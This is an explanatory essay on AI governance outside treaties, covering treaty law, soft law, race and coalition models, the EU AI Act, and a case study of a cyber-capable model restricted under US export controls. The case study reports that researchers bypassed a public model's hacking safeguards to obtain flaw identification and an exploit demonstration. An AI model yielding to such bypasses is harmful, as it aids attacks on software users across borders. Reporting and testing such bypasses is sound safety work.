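# AI development outside international agreements: the risks, and how voluntary coalitions compare with binding treaties

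## What international agreements on AI are and where they leave gaps

International agreements on artificial intelligence are commitments that governments, and sometimes companies, make to one another about how they will build, use or oversee AI systems. An agreement can be a binding treaty, which creates duties under international law for the states that ratify it. Far more often it is a non-binding declaration, code of conduct or pledge, also called soft law, which creates political expectations but no legal duties. No binding treaty devoted to AI was in force in late 2026, although the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, had opened one for signature. Most AI development therefore takes place under national law, company policy or no rules at all.

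### How states make a treaty

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets the rules for making treaties, defines a treaty as a written agreement between states, governed by international law, whatever its title. A company cannot be a party, so a treaty on AI would apply to the firms that build it only through the laws that member states pass at home.

Negotiators first settle a text. Every state that helped draft it has to agree to it, except at an international conference, where two-thirds of those voting are normally enough. Governments then sign. For most major treaties, signing does not yet bind a state to the terms, but it does oblige the state to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose until it makes clear that it will not join.

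A state becomes legally bound by a treaty when it ratifies it, a separate step from signing. It usually does this by depositing a formal document with an agreed custodian, such as the UN Secretary-General. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, the time between signing and ratifying allows governments to win approval at home and pass any legislation the treaty requires. A state that did not sign can usually join later by acceding, which has the same legal effect as ratification.

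A treaty between many states typically enters into force only after a fixed number have ratified it. Some treaties also require ratification by particular kinds of state, or add a waiting period. This can take years. States adopted the Vienna Convention in May 1969, but it did not enter into force until January 1980. A companion convention of 1986, on treaties with international organisations, had still not entered into force when the UN published its guide in 1999.

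Once a treaty is in force, its members must carry it out in good faith and cannot use domestic law as an excuse for breaking it. However, a state can attach a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes certain provisions as they apply to that state, unless the treaty forbids this or the reservation would defeat the treaty's purpose.

### Declarations, codes and company pledges

States often choose the word "declaration" to signal that they do not intend to create legal duties, as they did with the Rio Declaration on the environment in 1992. But a declaration is a treaty if the parties meant to bind themselves, as Britain and China did in their 1984 Joint Declaration on Hong Kong. A code of conduct is usually a longer, more practical non-binding text. A company pledge is further from a treaty, because a firm makes it alone or with other firms, and no state has a claim under international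 law if the firm drops it.

Governments have practical reasons to prefer soft law for AI. K4DD's *Shaping the Future of AI* (2025), by researchers at Britain's Institute of Development Studies, explains that non-binding texts are quicker to adopt and easier to adapt, and that more states join because breaking them carries no built-in penalty. Such texts also leave room for businesses and civil society to take part. UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, issued its Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in 2021, and it applies to all 194 of the agency's member states. K4DD called it "theoretically effective" because it was so widely adopted, but wide adoption is not evidence that any state has changed what it does.

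A treaty gives states legal remedies, even though it has no police force to enforce it. A state injured by a breach can make a formal claim, demand restitution or compensation, and take proportionate countermeasures. Under a non-binding declaration, it can only argue, complain and apply political pressure. Non-binding texts do sometimes lead to binding law. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 was openly aspirational, but states later made much of it binding in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

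### Obligation, precision and delegation

Agreements differ in more ways than whether they are binding. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) places them on three scales, each of which is a matter of degree and can vary independently of the others.

Obligation is the extent to which a rule is legally binding. It ranges from an unconditional duty to an explicit statement that the parties intend no legal effect, and many rules fall in between. Some treaties oblige their members only to "endeavor" to do something. Most arms control treaties let a member leave if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk, and no other party can overrule that decision.

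Precision is how clearly a rule specifies the conduct it requires, permits or forbids. Delegation is the authority that states give a third party to interpret and apply the rules and settle disputes. Delegation is high when a court's judgments bind the parties, lower in mediation, and lowest when the parties only bargain with each other.

Legally binding agreements are not always more detailed than non-binding ones, as two environmental agreements show. The 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer is a treaty, yet most of its substantive commitments only urge action in general terms. Agenda 21, the plan that governments adopted at the 1992 Rio conference on environment and development, has no legal force but contains detailed norms on many subjects. Abbott and colleagues rated these two and several others as follows.

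| Agreement | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization agreement on intellectual property | High | High | High |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer (1987) | High | High | Low |
| Vienna ozone convention (1985) | High | Low | Low |
| Agenda 21 (1992) | Low | High | Moderate |
| Group of 7 | Low | Low | Low |

Precise wording matters more in international agreements than in domestic law. Domestic courts and agencies can give a vague standard such as "due care" a definite meaning over time. Few such bodies exist internationally, so those governed by a vague rule mostly interpret it themselves. If AI developers promised to take "appropriate" safety measures, they would mostly decide for themselves what that meant. But a precise rule is not always stricter. In an example from Abbott and colleagues, a speed limit of 55 miles an hour has no effect on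 drivers who normally do 50, while a rule to "drive slowly" might. Similarly, a detailed AI code that required only the tests developers already run would not change what they do.

They deliberately left compliance out of their definition so that people could still ask whether legal form improves it. They also did not assume that more law is better. They thought further research was needed on whether the difference between binding and non-binding texts has much practical effect when no strong third party backs the rules, although the care that states take over the wording suggests that states believe it does.

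### Participation, scope and compliance

An agreement can fall short by leaving out actors, by leaving out activities, or because its members do not do what they promised.

The *participation gap* consists of the states or developers that have not joined an agreement. A treaty creates no obligations for an outside state without that state's consent. The main exception is customary international law, through which a treaty rule can come to bind outside states if states generally accept it as law. Rules specific to AI have hardly had time to gain that acceptance.

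The number of countries in an AI agreement is a poor measure of how much AI development it covers. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), by a group of forty experts, reports that institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, those in China 35 and those in all other countries 13. The United States also had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China 15%. An agreement that every country except those two joined would therefore cover about one notable model in eight and a tenth of that computing power. The report also cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. Their absence leaves little frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) uncovered, but it means they have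 no say over systems that their own people use.

A *scope gap* is a set of activities that an agreement doesn't cover, even for those who have joined. Agreements often leave out military AI. For example, the General Assembly limited the UN panel's work to the non-military domain. A reservation creates a scope gap only for the state that makes it.

The *compliance gap* is the difference between what members promised and what they do. Finding it requires a promise definite enough to check and a means of verification, so that one party can check whether another is keeping the agreement. Many treaty provisions fail the first requirement because, as Abbott and colleagues observed, they are so general that nobody can meaningfully assess compliance with them.

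Negotiators can often narrow one gap only by widening another. If they exclude military uses to persuade a reluctant state to sign, the agreement gains a member but covers fewer uses of AI. If they drop penalties, more states may join, but fewer may change their behaviour.

### Outside an agreement, but often under some law

AI that no international AI agreement covers may still be subject to many laws. Strictly speaking, AI development is unregulated only if no binding rule, national or international, applies to it, and less development meets that definition than the term suggests. The European Union's AI Act is binding across its member states, and China has binding rules on algorithms and generative AI. Ordinary laws on privacy, fraud and discrimination still apply when someone uses a computer model.

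General treaties also apply to AI, because states wrote them without regard to any particular technology. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects privacy, freedom of thought and participation in public affairs, and the UN panel cited it when discussing faked recordings of politicians during elections. The law of armed conflict governs an attack whether a person or a program picked the target. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids its member states to develop biological weapons, with or without AI.

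These treaties bind states, however, and mostly concern what people do with a technology and whom it harms. None of them sets a standard for how a private developer should train a model or what tests it should run before releasing one. That omission is the main argument for an agreement specifically on AI.

### What the UN's scientific panel found

In July 2026, the UN panel published the broadest recent survey of existing AI governance. It reported more than 40 types of governance instrument, from legislation to codes of ethics, technical standards and developers' own commitments. The panel judged these instruments fragmented, concentrated at the level of companies, and insufficient. Few include a way to measure their effect in the world. Some have no means of measurement, and others count only inputs. The panel warned that without effective measurement, governance risks "becoming symbolic".

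The figure is a count of types, so the number of individual texts must be larger. UN News' *AI explained*, a summary for the public, changed it to more than 40 frameworks and guidelines, which is a different and smaller claim.

Leading developers have begun to hold back models that exceed certain risk thresholds, but they define those thresholds themselves, without standardised evaluation or outside verification. They also design most of the safety tests. Apart from some disclosures that the law requires, government experts mainly see the test data that companies choose to share. The panel wanted a mixture of binding and soft law, and described the existing forums for discussion, from summits to standards bodies, as "thematic, partial and ad hoc".

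The panel called the evidence on the effectiveness of governance instruments thin and listed it among the subjects on which it could not yet draw confident conclusions. Such evidence cannot show whether voluntary measures work or fail, and it is also hard to reconcile with the word "insufficient". Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, criticized the panel for dwelling on the inadequacy of largely untested frameworks instead of building on instruments already in operation, such as the EU's AI Act and China's rules. The criticism seems fair as far as it goes. These laws are new and have had little time to show results.

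### The panel's members and the dispute over its independence

The panel does scientific work and has no power to regulate. The General Assembly created it in 2025, and its forty members serve in a personal capacity. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair it. The United States, China and Germany have two members each, and 34 other countries have one each. The July document expresses a "broad consensus", though no member has to endorse every point. The United Nations (2026) expects the first full report in 2027. The panel's findings also inform a Global Dialogue in which governments discuss AI governance.

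States disagreed about the UN's artificial intelligence panel from the outset. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, 117 states voted for the list of members on 12 February 2026, the United States and Paraguay voted against it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the expert Russia had nominated, citing his links with Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank.

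Another critic, Tony Oweke, had negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he pointed out that four of the panel's forty members have their main jobs at large American technology companies. He added that governments could not agree on detailed principles, so they founded the panel on a vague resolution that did not specify how it would get its rules of procedure. By contrast, the UN's climate and biodiversity panels each have a plenary of member states that decides such rules, including those on conflicts of interest.

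Tucker and colleagues found no published declarations of interests for the panel's members. The panel had named its donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts or conditions of their funding. Tucker and colleagues stressed that none of this was evidence of capture. Virginia Dignum, one of Tucker's colleagues, had sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating such a panel. Ahmed (2026) reported in September that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest after the British newspaper *Byline Times* described the panel's ties to donors who had financed AI companies the panel assessed.

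The dispute casts less doubt on the panel's findings on governance than on some of its others. A panel biased towards the industry would have had little reason to stress that developers set their own safety thresholds and that nobody outside the companies verifies them. Industry ties would be a greater concern where the panel relied on developers' own evidence about what their systems can do, as Tucker and colleagues argued it often did.

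## Why AI built outside an agreement may endanger people elsewhere

The lack of an international standard for training and testing AI models matters to people in other countries only if a developer's choices can hurt them and their own government can do little about it. The argument that it does matter has four premises:

1. Some of the harm that AI can do crosses borders.
2. National law mostly stops at borders. A government can regulate what companies sell on its territory, but it cannot inspect or halt a training run abroad.
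3. Restraint is costly. Thorough testing and delayed releases take time and money.
4. Rivals who do not restrain themselves gain an advantage, in sales or in military power.

The conclusion is that developers and states that cannot count on their rivals' restraint will take more risk than they would all choose together.

All four premises are empirical, and each can be true of one kind of AI and false of another. An unfair hiring program that one employer uses harms people in one place, so *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is too sweeping when it calls AI "a technology that does not respect borders". Harm crosses borders when people abroad can use or copy a model, as they can with open-weight models, or when the damage spreads, as a computer virus does. The cost of restraint also varies, since some safety testing makes a product more reliable and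 partly pays for itself.

The fourth premise is the hardest to check, because it is largely a prediction. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that those who abandon safety may be the first to build superintelligence, and that officials afraid of falling behind a rival might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches a similar result with a formal model, in which a state that pauses alone loses security relative to a rival that continues. But the model assumes states value being ahead over being safe.

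### How a race lowers safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition can push developers to take fewer precautions. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team receives a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins the race. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Reducing safety therefore raises a team's score, but makes disaster more likely if that team wins.

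A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity" towards the rival. A team with zero enmity does not care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Enmity can be high even if the teams do not hate each other, such as when a firm would lose its whole market to the winner.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *s* × *e*. On the other side, the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and that win is now more dangerous by *ε*. The gain and the loss balance when

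*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*),

or at full safety if *µ* is at least *e* × *n*. With *µ* and *e* both equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Extra teams raise the risk because each was less likely to win anyway, and so has less to lose by cutting safety. If enmity between two teams falls to 0.5, the risk disappears. A higher *µ* also lowers the risk, because skill then counts for more than corner-cutting.

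Knowing more about rivals can raise the risk of disaster. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a *µ* of 2, the formulas give no risk if the teams know nothing about capabilities, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if everyone's are public. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to cut safety, as does a leader that sees a rival close behind. But when enmity is low and skill matters little, making capabilities public can be safer than keeping them private. And when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, adding teams lowers the risk, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that cut safety.

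In this model the teams choose once and cannot react to each other. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two firms that advance over time and each decide when to stop for good, while the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits grows. A firm keeps going whatever its rival does if the risk is low compared with the profits, but prefers to stop if the risk is high and its rival stops too. The paper opens with a real example from January 2026, when Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked if he would favour a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

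Information mostly helps in this newer model. This is consistent with Armstrong and colleagues, because the two models concern different information. In the earlier model, teams learn how capable their rivals are, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn whether a rival has stopped, which is what verification under an agreement would tell them. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, the race ends at a definite point. If the news travels slowly enough, both may race until disaster. Trust also matters. In a version where both firms would be better off stopping immediately, a firm will not stop if it thinks its rival is quite likely to be the kind that never does, and disaster is then certain. At middling levels of trust, somewhat faster detection can do harm at first, because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

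There is little direct evidence on how people behave in such a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants for a game of at least five rounds. In each round, a player chose either "Safe" development, which moved them one step, or "Unsafe" development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately but raised the chance of a setback if they won or tied. The results supported neither of the two preregistered hypotheses. Players took as many risks when the maximum chance of a setback was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. An unplanned analysis of 338 players found that they were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. There was weaker evidence for the effect in the paper's title, since falling behind was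 statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. A setback also affected only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment does not show how willing people are to endanger outsiders.

### Why only a few states may join

States often fail to agree on restraint even when it would make them all safer, and the economist Scott Barrett explained why. No court can make a sovereign state join a treaty, so an agreement has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member can gain by leaving and no outsider can gain by joining. In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1998) assumed that states are identical and that members always keep their promises. These assumptions leave out the compliance gap and isolate the problem of free riding, in which a state benefits from others' restraint without restraining itself.

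In an example with ten states, each state that restrains itself loses 3.5 and gives each of the ten, including itself, a benefit of 1. No state restrains itself alone, because it would lose 3.5 to gain 1. If several states restrain themselves together, each member gets a benefit of 1 for every member, minus the 3.5 it loses, while each outsider gets the same benefit without losing anything. Three members would lose 0.5 each overall and would do better to give up restraint. Four members would gain 0.5 each, so four is the smallest coalition that benefits its members. It is also stable, because if one member left, the other three would give up restraint too and the leaver's gain would fall from 0.5 to zero.

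| Members | Each member nets | Each outsider nets | Each outsider nets with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 | 2 |
| 9 | 5.5 | 9 | 6 |
| 10 | 6.5 | – | – |

A fifth state would net 1.5 by joining but gets 4 by staying out, and the four members continue either way, so it stays out. An agreement among all ten would give each state 6.5, but it would collapse for the same reason. A state that left would get 9, and the other nine would still net 5.5 each by continuing, so any threat to abandon the agreement in response would not be credible. The coalition of four produces a total gain of 26 for the ten states, out of a possible 65.

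A penalty on outsiders changes this if it exceeds 2.5, the amount a state loses by joining. With a penalty of 3, the fifth state gets 1 outside and 1.5 inside, so it joins. Every later state is also better off joining, up to the tenth, which would get 6 outside and 6.5 inside. Once all ten have joined, the penalty applies to no one.

In general, the number of members is the smallest whole number above the cost of restraint divided by its benefit. If restraint cost 1.5, full cooperation would be worth 8.5 to each state, but just two would join. If it cost 8.5, nine would join, but full cooperation would be worth just 1.5 to each. Barrett concluded that states are least able to cooperate when they have most to gain from it. The exact numbers depend on the assumptions. In another version of his model, which the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) published with different costs and benefits,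 three of ten states join and capture about an eighth of the possible gain.

AI differs from the example in that the states are very unequal, with the United States and China far ahead of the rest. This can help, because in Barrett's model two states can always sustain full cooperation, since the agreement ends and both lose if either leaves. But it helps only if both governments think restraint is worth what they give up, and only until developers elsewhere catch up.

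Penalties are also riskier in practice than in the table. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) points out that outsiders can retaliate with tariffs. At best, there is then a tipping point, and states want to join only if enough others do. In the paper's laboratory experiment, groups that required a large enough majority before penalties took effect tried them less often, but coordinated more successfully when they did, and were better off overall.

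### When a single unsafe developer is enough

Barrett's ten-state example assumes that every state's restraint helps a little. If a single unsafe developer can instead cause the whole harm, each of the ten states gets a benefit of 10 when all of them restrain their developers, and nothing when even one does not.

States no longer gain from free riding. If a state leaves a complete agreement, its gain falls from 6.5 to zero, so no penalty is needed to keep it in. But a coalition of four is now useless, and so is a coalition of nine. Its members would each give up 3.5 and get nothing in return, so either all states restrain themselves or none do.

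Smallpox eradication had this structure. Ruhr University Bochum's *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2021), lecture slides on a later article by Barrett, describes a game in which a country gets the full reward for eliminating the disease at home only if every other country eliminates it too. In a talk on climate policy, Barrett (2016) called the international system "very bad at enforcement" but "very good at coordination", which suggests that problems like this should be easier to solve than those that require enforcement.

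Agreements to restrain AI would still require a great deal of trust. In the example with ten states, a state should restrain itself only if it thinks there is more than a 35% chance that all nine others will. If it judges each state separately, it must think each is about 89% likely to restrain itself, or about 99% if there are a hundred developers instead of ten states. One government that thinks the danger is exaggerated can make the agreement fail for everyone.

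However, a developer that can cause a catastrophe will not necessarily do so. If each of ten unrestrained developers had an independent 2% chance of causing one, the total risk would be about 18%. A coalition that made four of them safe would cut it to about 11%. Partial agreements are then worth having, but free riding is also tempting. This seems more realistic for AI than assuming that any developer able to cause a catastrophe will cause one.

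Researchers disagree about the incentives that AI developers and states face. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) suggests that AI governance may be an assurance problem, in which each side would slow down if it were sure that the others would. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the common view that racing is a state's best choice whatever its rival does, partly on the grounds that racing makes the rival more likely to race. Verification may be enough for an agreement to work if states only need reassurance, but the agreement must also include penalties if some states would gain by cheating.

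### People who had no say

Besides the argument about danger, there is an ethical argument, which rests on the premise that people who impose a serious risk on others owe them a say in it, or at least some protection. On this view, a developer can wrong people abroad even if no harm results. A treaty between the United States and China alone would not fully answer this objection, however much safer it made AI.

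A more specific worry is "ethics dumping", a term from research ethics for moving work that would be unacceptable at home to places with weaker rules. There are a few examples in AI. *Decolonial AI* (Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020) applied the term to Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that tested its tools in Nigerian and Kenyan elections, in part because data protection was weaker there. In January 2023, Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* that Kenyan workers taking home less than $2 an hour had labelled descriptions of sexual abuse and violence to help OpenAI make ChatGPT safer.

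The clearest case of a company moving its testing because of a rule happened within one country, the United States. In December 2016, California revoked the registrations of Uber's self-driving test cars because the company had refused to get a testing permit. Uber took the cars to Arizona, which did not require one. In March 2018, one of its test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators mainly blamed the inattentive safety driver but listed Arizona's insufficient oversight among the contributing factors.

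These examples show that risky testing and unpleasant data work do move. They are weaker evidence that the motive is to escape a law, since low wages could explain the Kenyan contract. None involves a frontier developer taking its training or its most dangerous tests abroad to avoid regulation. Such developers may have had little reason to, since most are in the United States or China and, according to the British think tank Chatham House, the American government currently prefers to shield the industry from regulation. If one major country adopted strict rules, the incentive to move would grow.

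### How far EU law reaches

One objection to this argument is that a large market can regulate foreign developers without a treaty. The EU's AI Act applies to companies that place general-purpose AI models on the European market, wherever they are based. Most developers outside the EU must appoint a representative there and document their models. Those with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These rules became enforceable on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

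The EU's rules could have effects beyond Europe. CeSIA's *International Governance*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, describes two forms of this "Brussels Effect". Companies may follow EU standards everywhere because making two versions of a product is expensive, or other governments may copy the EU's law.

So national or regional law can apply to developers abroad. But the Act depends on access to the European market, which leaves large gaps. It does not cover military AI or research on a model before its release, and it gives regulators little power over a model that a foreign laboratory keeps for its own use. A developer can also withhold a model from Europe, as Meta did in 2024 with models that process images as well as text.

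Chatham House wrote that the Brussels Effect "has yet to materialize in AI", because many governments that might have copied the EU have turned to lighter rules or deals with the United States or China. It also called the EU's code of practice for these models non-binding and vulnerable to political pressure. That is true of the code, but the Act's underlying duties are binding. The Commission had held its enforcement powers for only four months by early December 2026, so it is too soon to say how foreign developers will respond. The Act seems likely to do more about the products Europeans use than about accidents in laboratories abroad.

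### Developers' own reasons for caution

Developers also want to avoid disasters. An accident can drive away customers, lead to lawsuits and damage their reputation, and many of their staff care about safety for its own sake. The race model reflects this by assuming that a team gets nothing if there is a disaster. In the model, every team chooses full safety without any rules if skill matters enough and enmity between teams is low enough.

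These motives produce too little restraint when most of the harm would fall on others. In the ten-state example, a state receives only a tenth of the benefit of its own restraint, so it restrains itself much less than would be best for all ten. A company that weighs only its own losses has a similar reason to do too little. Chatham House adds that firms have commercial reasons to resist costly measures such as transparency and verification, especially when competition rewards secrecy and speed. And if Hassabis and Amodei meant what they said, even developers who want to slow down do not think they can do it alone.

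### Thierer's objection

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, argues that global control of AI would be unwise and would probably fail. In the R Street Institute's *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, he calls bans and pauses largely futile because many nations will not agree to them. He says no major power will give up advanced AI while its adversaries are developing it, openly or in secret, so rules would bind only the law-abiding. He also warns that reducing one existential risk can create another, including war. He accepts that treaties can help with some malicious uses. He favours constant communication, professional norms and soft law, and wants the United States to keep up with its adversaries' capabilities.

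A related worry is that global rules would slow useful work, such as the search for new medicines. How serious this is depends on what the rules cover. A requirement to test the few most capable models before release would not affect most AI research, though it would delay the benefits of those models. A general pause would delay far more useful work than a testing requirement.

Thierer's point that law-abiding states would fall behind is harder to answer. It is Barrett's participation problem with an added difficulty, since a state might join and then cheat in secret. But Thierer's reason for expecting failure, that no power will restrain itself while its rivals advance, applies mainly to unilateral restraint. A treaty can make each side's duties conditional on the other's, and can be written to take effect only after the states that matter have joined. This works only if those states can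 detect cheating. If they cannot, Thierer is right that honest states would fall behind, and communication alone would not solve the problem. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms with too little trust in each other keep racing even when both would rather stop.

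## Claude Mythos and control of a model that finds security flaws

On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model so good at finding security flaws in software that the company chose not to offer it to the public. The case is a good test of the safety argument because the harm crosses borders. Banks, hospitals and governments all over the world run the same operating systems and browsers, so someone who finds a flaw in this software can attack targets in any country.

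### What the model could do

Attackers and defenders both begin by finding the flaw, so a model that helps one side can help the other. The United Nations panel on AI used the case as an example in its July report. It reported that "frontier preview models" succeeded 83.1% of the time on CyberGym, a test of 1,507 tasks in which a model must reproduce a known flaw in real software, compared with 66.6% for the previous generation and 22.6% for the best models a year earlier. The panel did not name the models, but DataNorth's *Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview with focus on cybersecurity*, a consultancy's blog post, attributes the 83.1% score to Mythos Preview and the 66.6% score to an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6.

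The panel also reported that Mozilla fixed about 20 to 30 security bugs a month in its Firefox browser in 2025 and 423 in April 2026, after it had started using advanced models. The panel called this a 1,000% surge, though by its own figures the monthly number rose at least fourteenfold.

Neither figure measures danger directly. Reproducing a known flaw is easier than discovering one, and the number of fixes depends partly on how hard Mozilla looked. But the panel also described new discoveries, including a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The British government's AI Security Institute also found, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, that the model was a step up on its predecessors and significantly better at simulated attacks that take many steps.

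### Who got access

Anthropic gave the model to organisations that would use it to find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The company promised them up to $100 million in free use of the model.

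All eleven named partners are American. Cameron Kerry, a former acting US commerce secretary, recalls in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* (2026) hearing foreign diplomats complain that the project was at first open only to US participants. But Britain's institute had tested the model, so at least one foreign government had some access.

About 150 more organisations, based in more than 15 countries, joined Project Glasswing on 2 June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company estimated that a major attack on most partners' code could affect over 100 million people. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that Anthropic declined to name the new members. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats a partial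 list of countries that the *Financial Times* got from one unnamed source. The list includes eight European countries, Australia, Canada, India, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea, and none in Africa or Latin America.

| Date (2026) | Who decided | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic | Mythos Preview goes to about 50 organisations |
| 2 June | Anthropic | About 150 more organisations join |
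| 9 June | Anthropic | Fable 5 opens to the public; a few partners get Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | US government, then Anthropic | The government bars foreign nationals from both models; Anthropic shuts them off for everyone |
| 26 June | US government | Listed US organisations may use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | US government | The controls end |
| 1 July | Anthropic | Fable 5 returns worldwide; Mythos 5 stays with a set of US organisations |
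| November | Anthropic | Vetted organisations can get a newer version, Mythos 5.2 |

The step on 9 June is the hardest to judge. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has safeguards that block requests for help with hacking. Only a week earlier, on 2 June, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built safeguards strong enough for a general release. The company later said that it had doubled the staff working on the safeguards in the month before the launch, and that testers, including the American and British governments, had spent thousands of hours trying to break them. So the safeguards may have been nearly finished on 2 June. But Anthropic itself decided they were good enough, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether competition hurried the decision.

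### The American order of 12 June

Three days after the launch, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter restricting both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and barred every foreign national from the two models, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it suspended access for everyone.

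The Commerce Department used its power under US export law to tell a company by letter that a particular export needs a licence. It had often used this power to keep chips from Chinese buyers, but Just Security, an American law journal, called the breadth of this order unprecedented. The government does not publish such letters, so the public record of this one consists of Anthropic's statements and reporting by journalists who obtained the correspondence. The dates in the two accounts agree.

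Kerry calls the order an embargo, which describes its effect well, but legally it was a licence requirement that the government could waive for chosen users. It did so two weeks later. In a letter quoted by Reddie (2026), Lutnick wrote that "certain trusted partners" no longer needed a licence for Mythos 5. The exemption covered listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

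It gradually emerged that the government had issued the order because Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to show how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese firm Moonshot AI, could find the same flaws. If so, the order denied foreigners something they could already get elsewhere, even from China. But this claim rests on Anthropic's own tests, and the company had an obvious interest in the result. Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and the government withdrew the controls on 30 June, after 18 days.

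Ending the controls did not restore foreign partners' earlier access. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to a set of US organisations and said it was still coordinating with the government about the rest. In September, tbreak, a technology site in the United Arab Emirates, found that the same was true of the next version, Mythos 5.1. By November, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* invited vetted security teams and life scientists to apply but did not list the eligible countries.

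The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic has said that the state should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute. It complained that "governments have no agreed-upon standard for when to act". The standard it proposed would score each method of bypassing safeguards by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to find.

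### What other states could do

No international rule on AI governed any of these decisions. Until 12 June, Anthropic decided under its own policy who could use Mythos. After that, US export law governed access, followed by an arrangement between the company and one government. Some general rules applied to people who might misuse the model. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, in force since 2004, requires its members to make hacking a crime whatever tool the hacker uses. Like the other general treaties, it doesn't set a safety standard for developers or give any state a right to use a model. The EU's AI Act can't make a company offer a model in Europe either. The UN panel wrote that the case exposed gaps in international governance and that access to such models was becoming a matter of international policy.

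Excluded states still benefit when a Glasswing partner repairs a widely used program, because the repair protects everyone who installs it, in any country. This is the best argument for starting with the big American software firms, whose products are used worldwide. The benefit depends on how quickly flaws are repaired and the repairs installed. Anthropic said in June that partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about two months, and that the bottleneck was now checking, reporting and fixing them. Attackers can also use a published repair to locate the flaw, so a hospital that installs updates months late may be worse off for a while. The UN panel considers countries in the global South especially exposed because they rely on foreign software and have fewer people to defend it.

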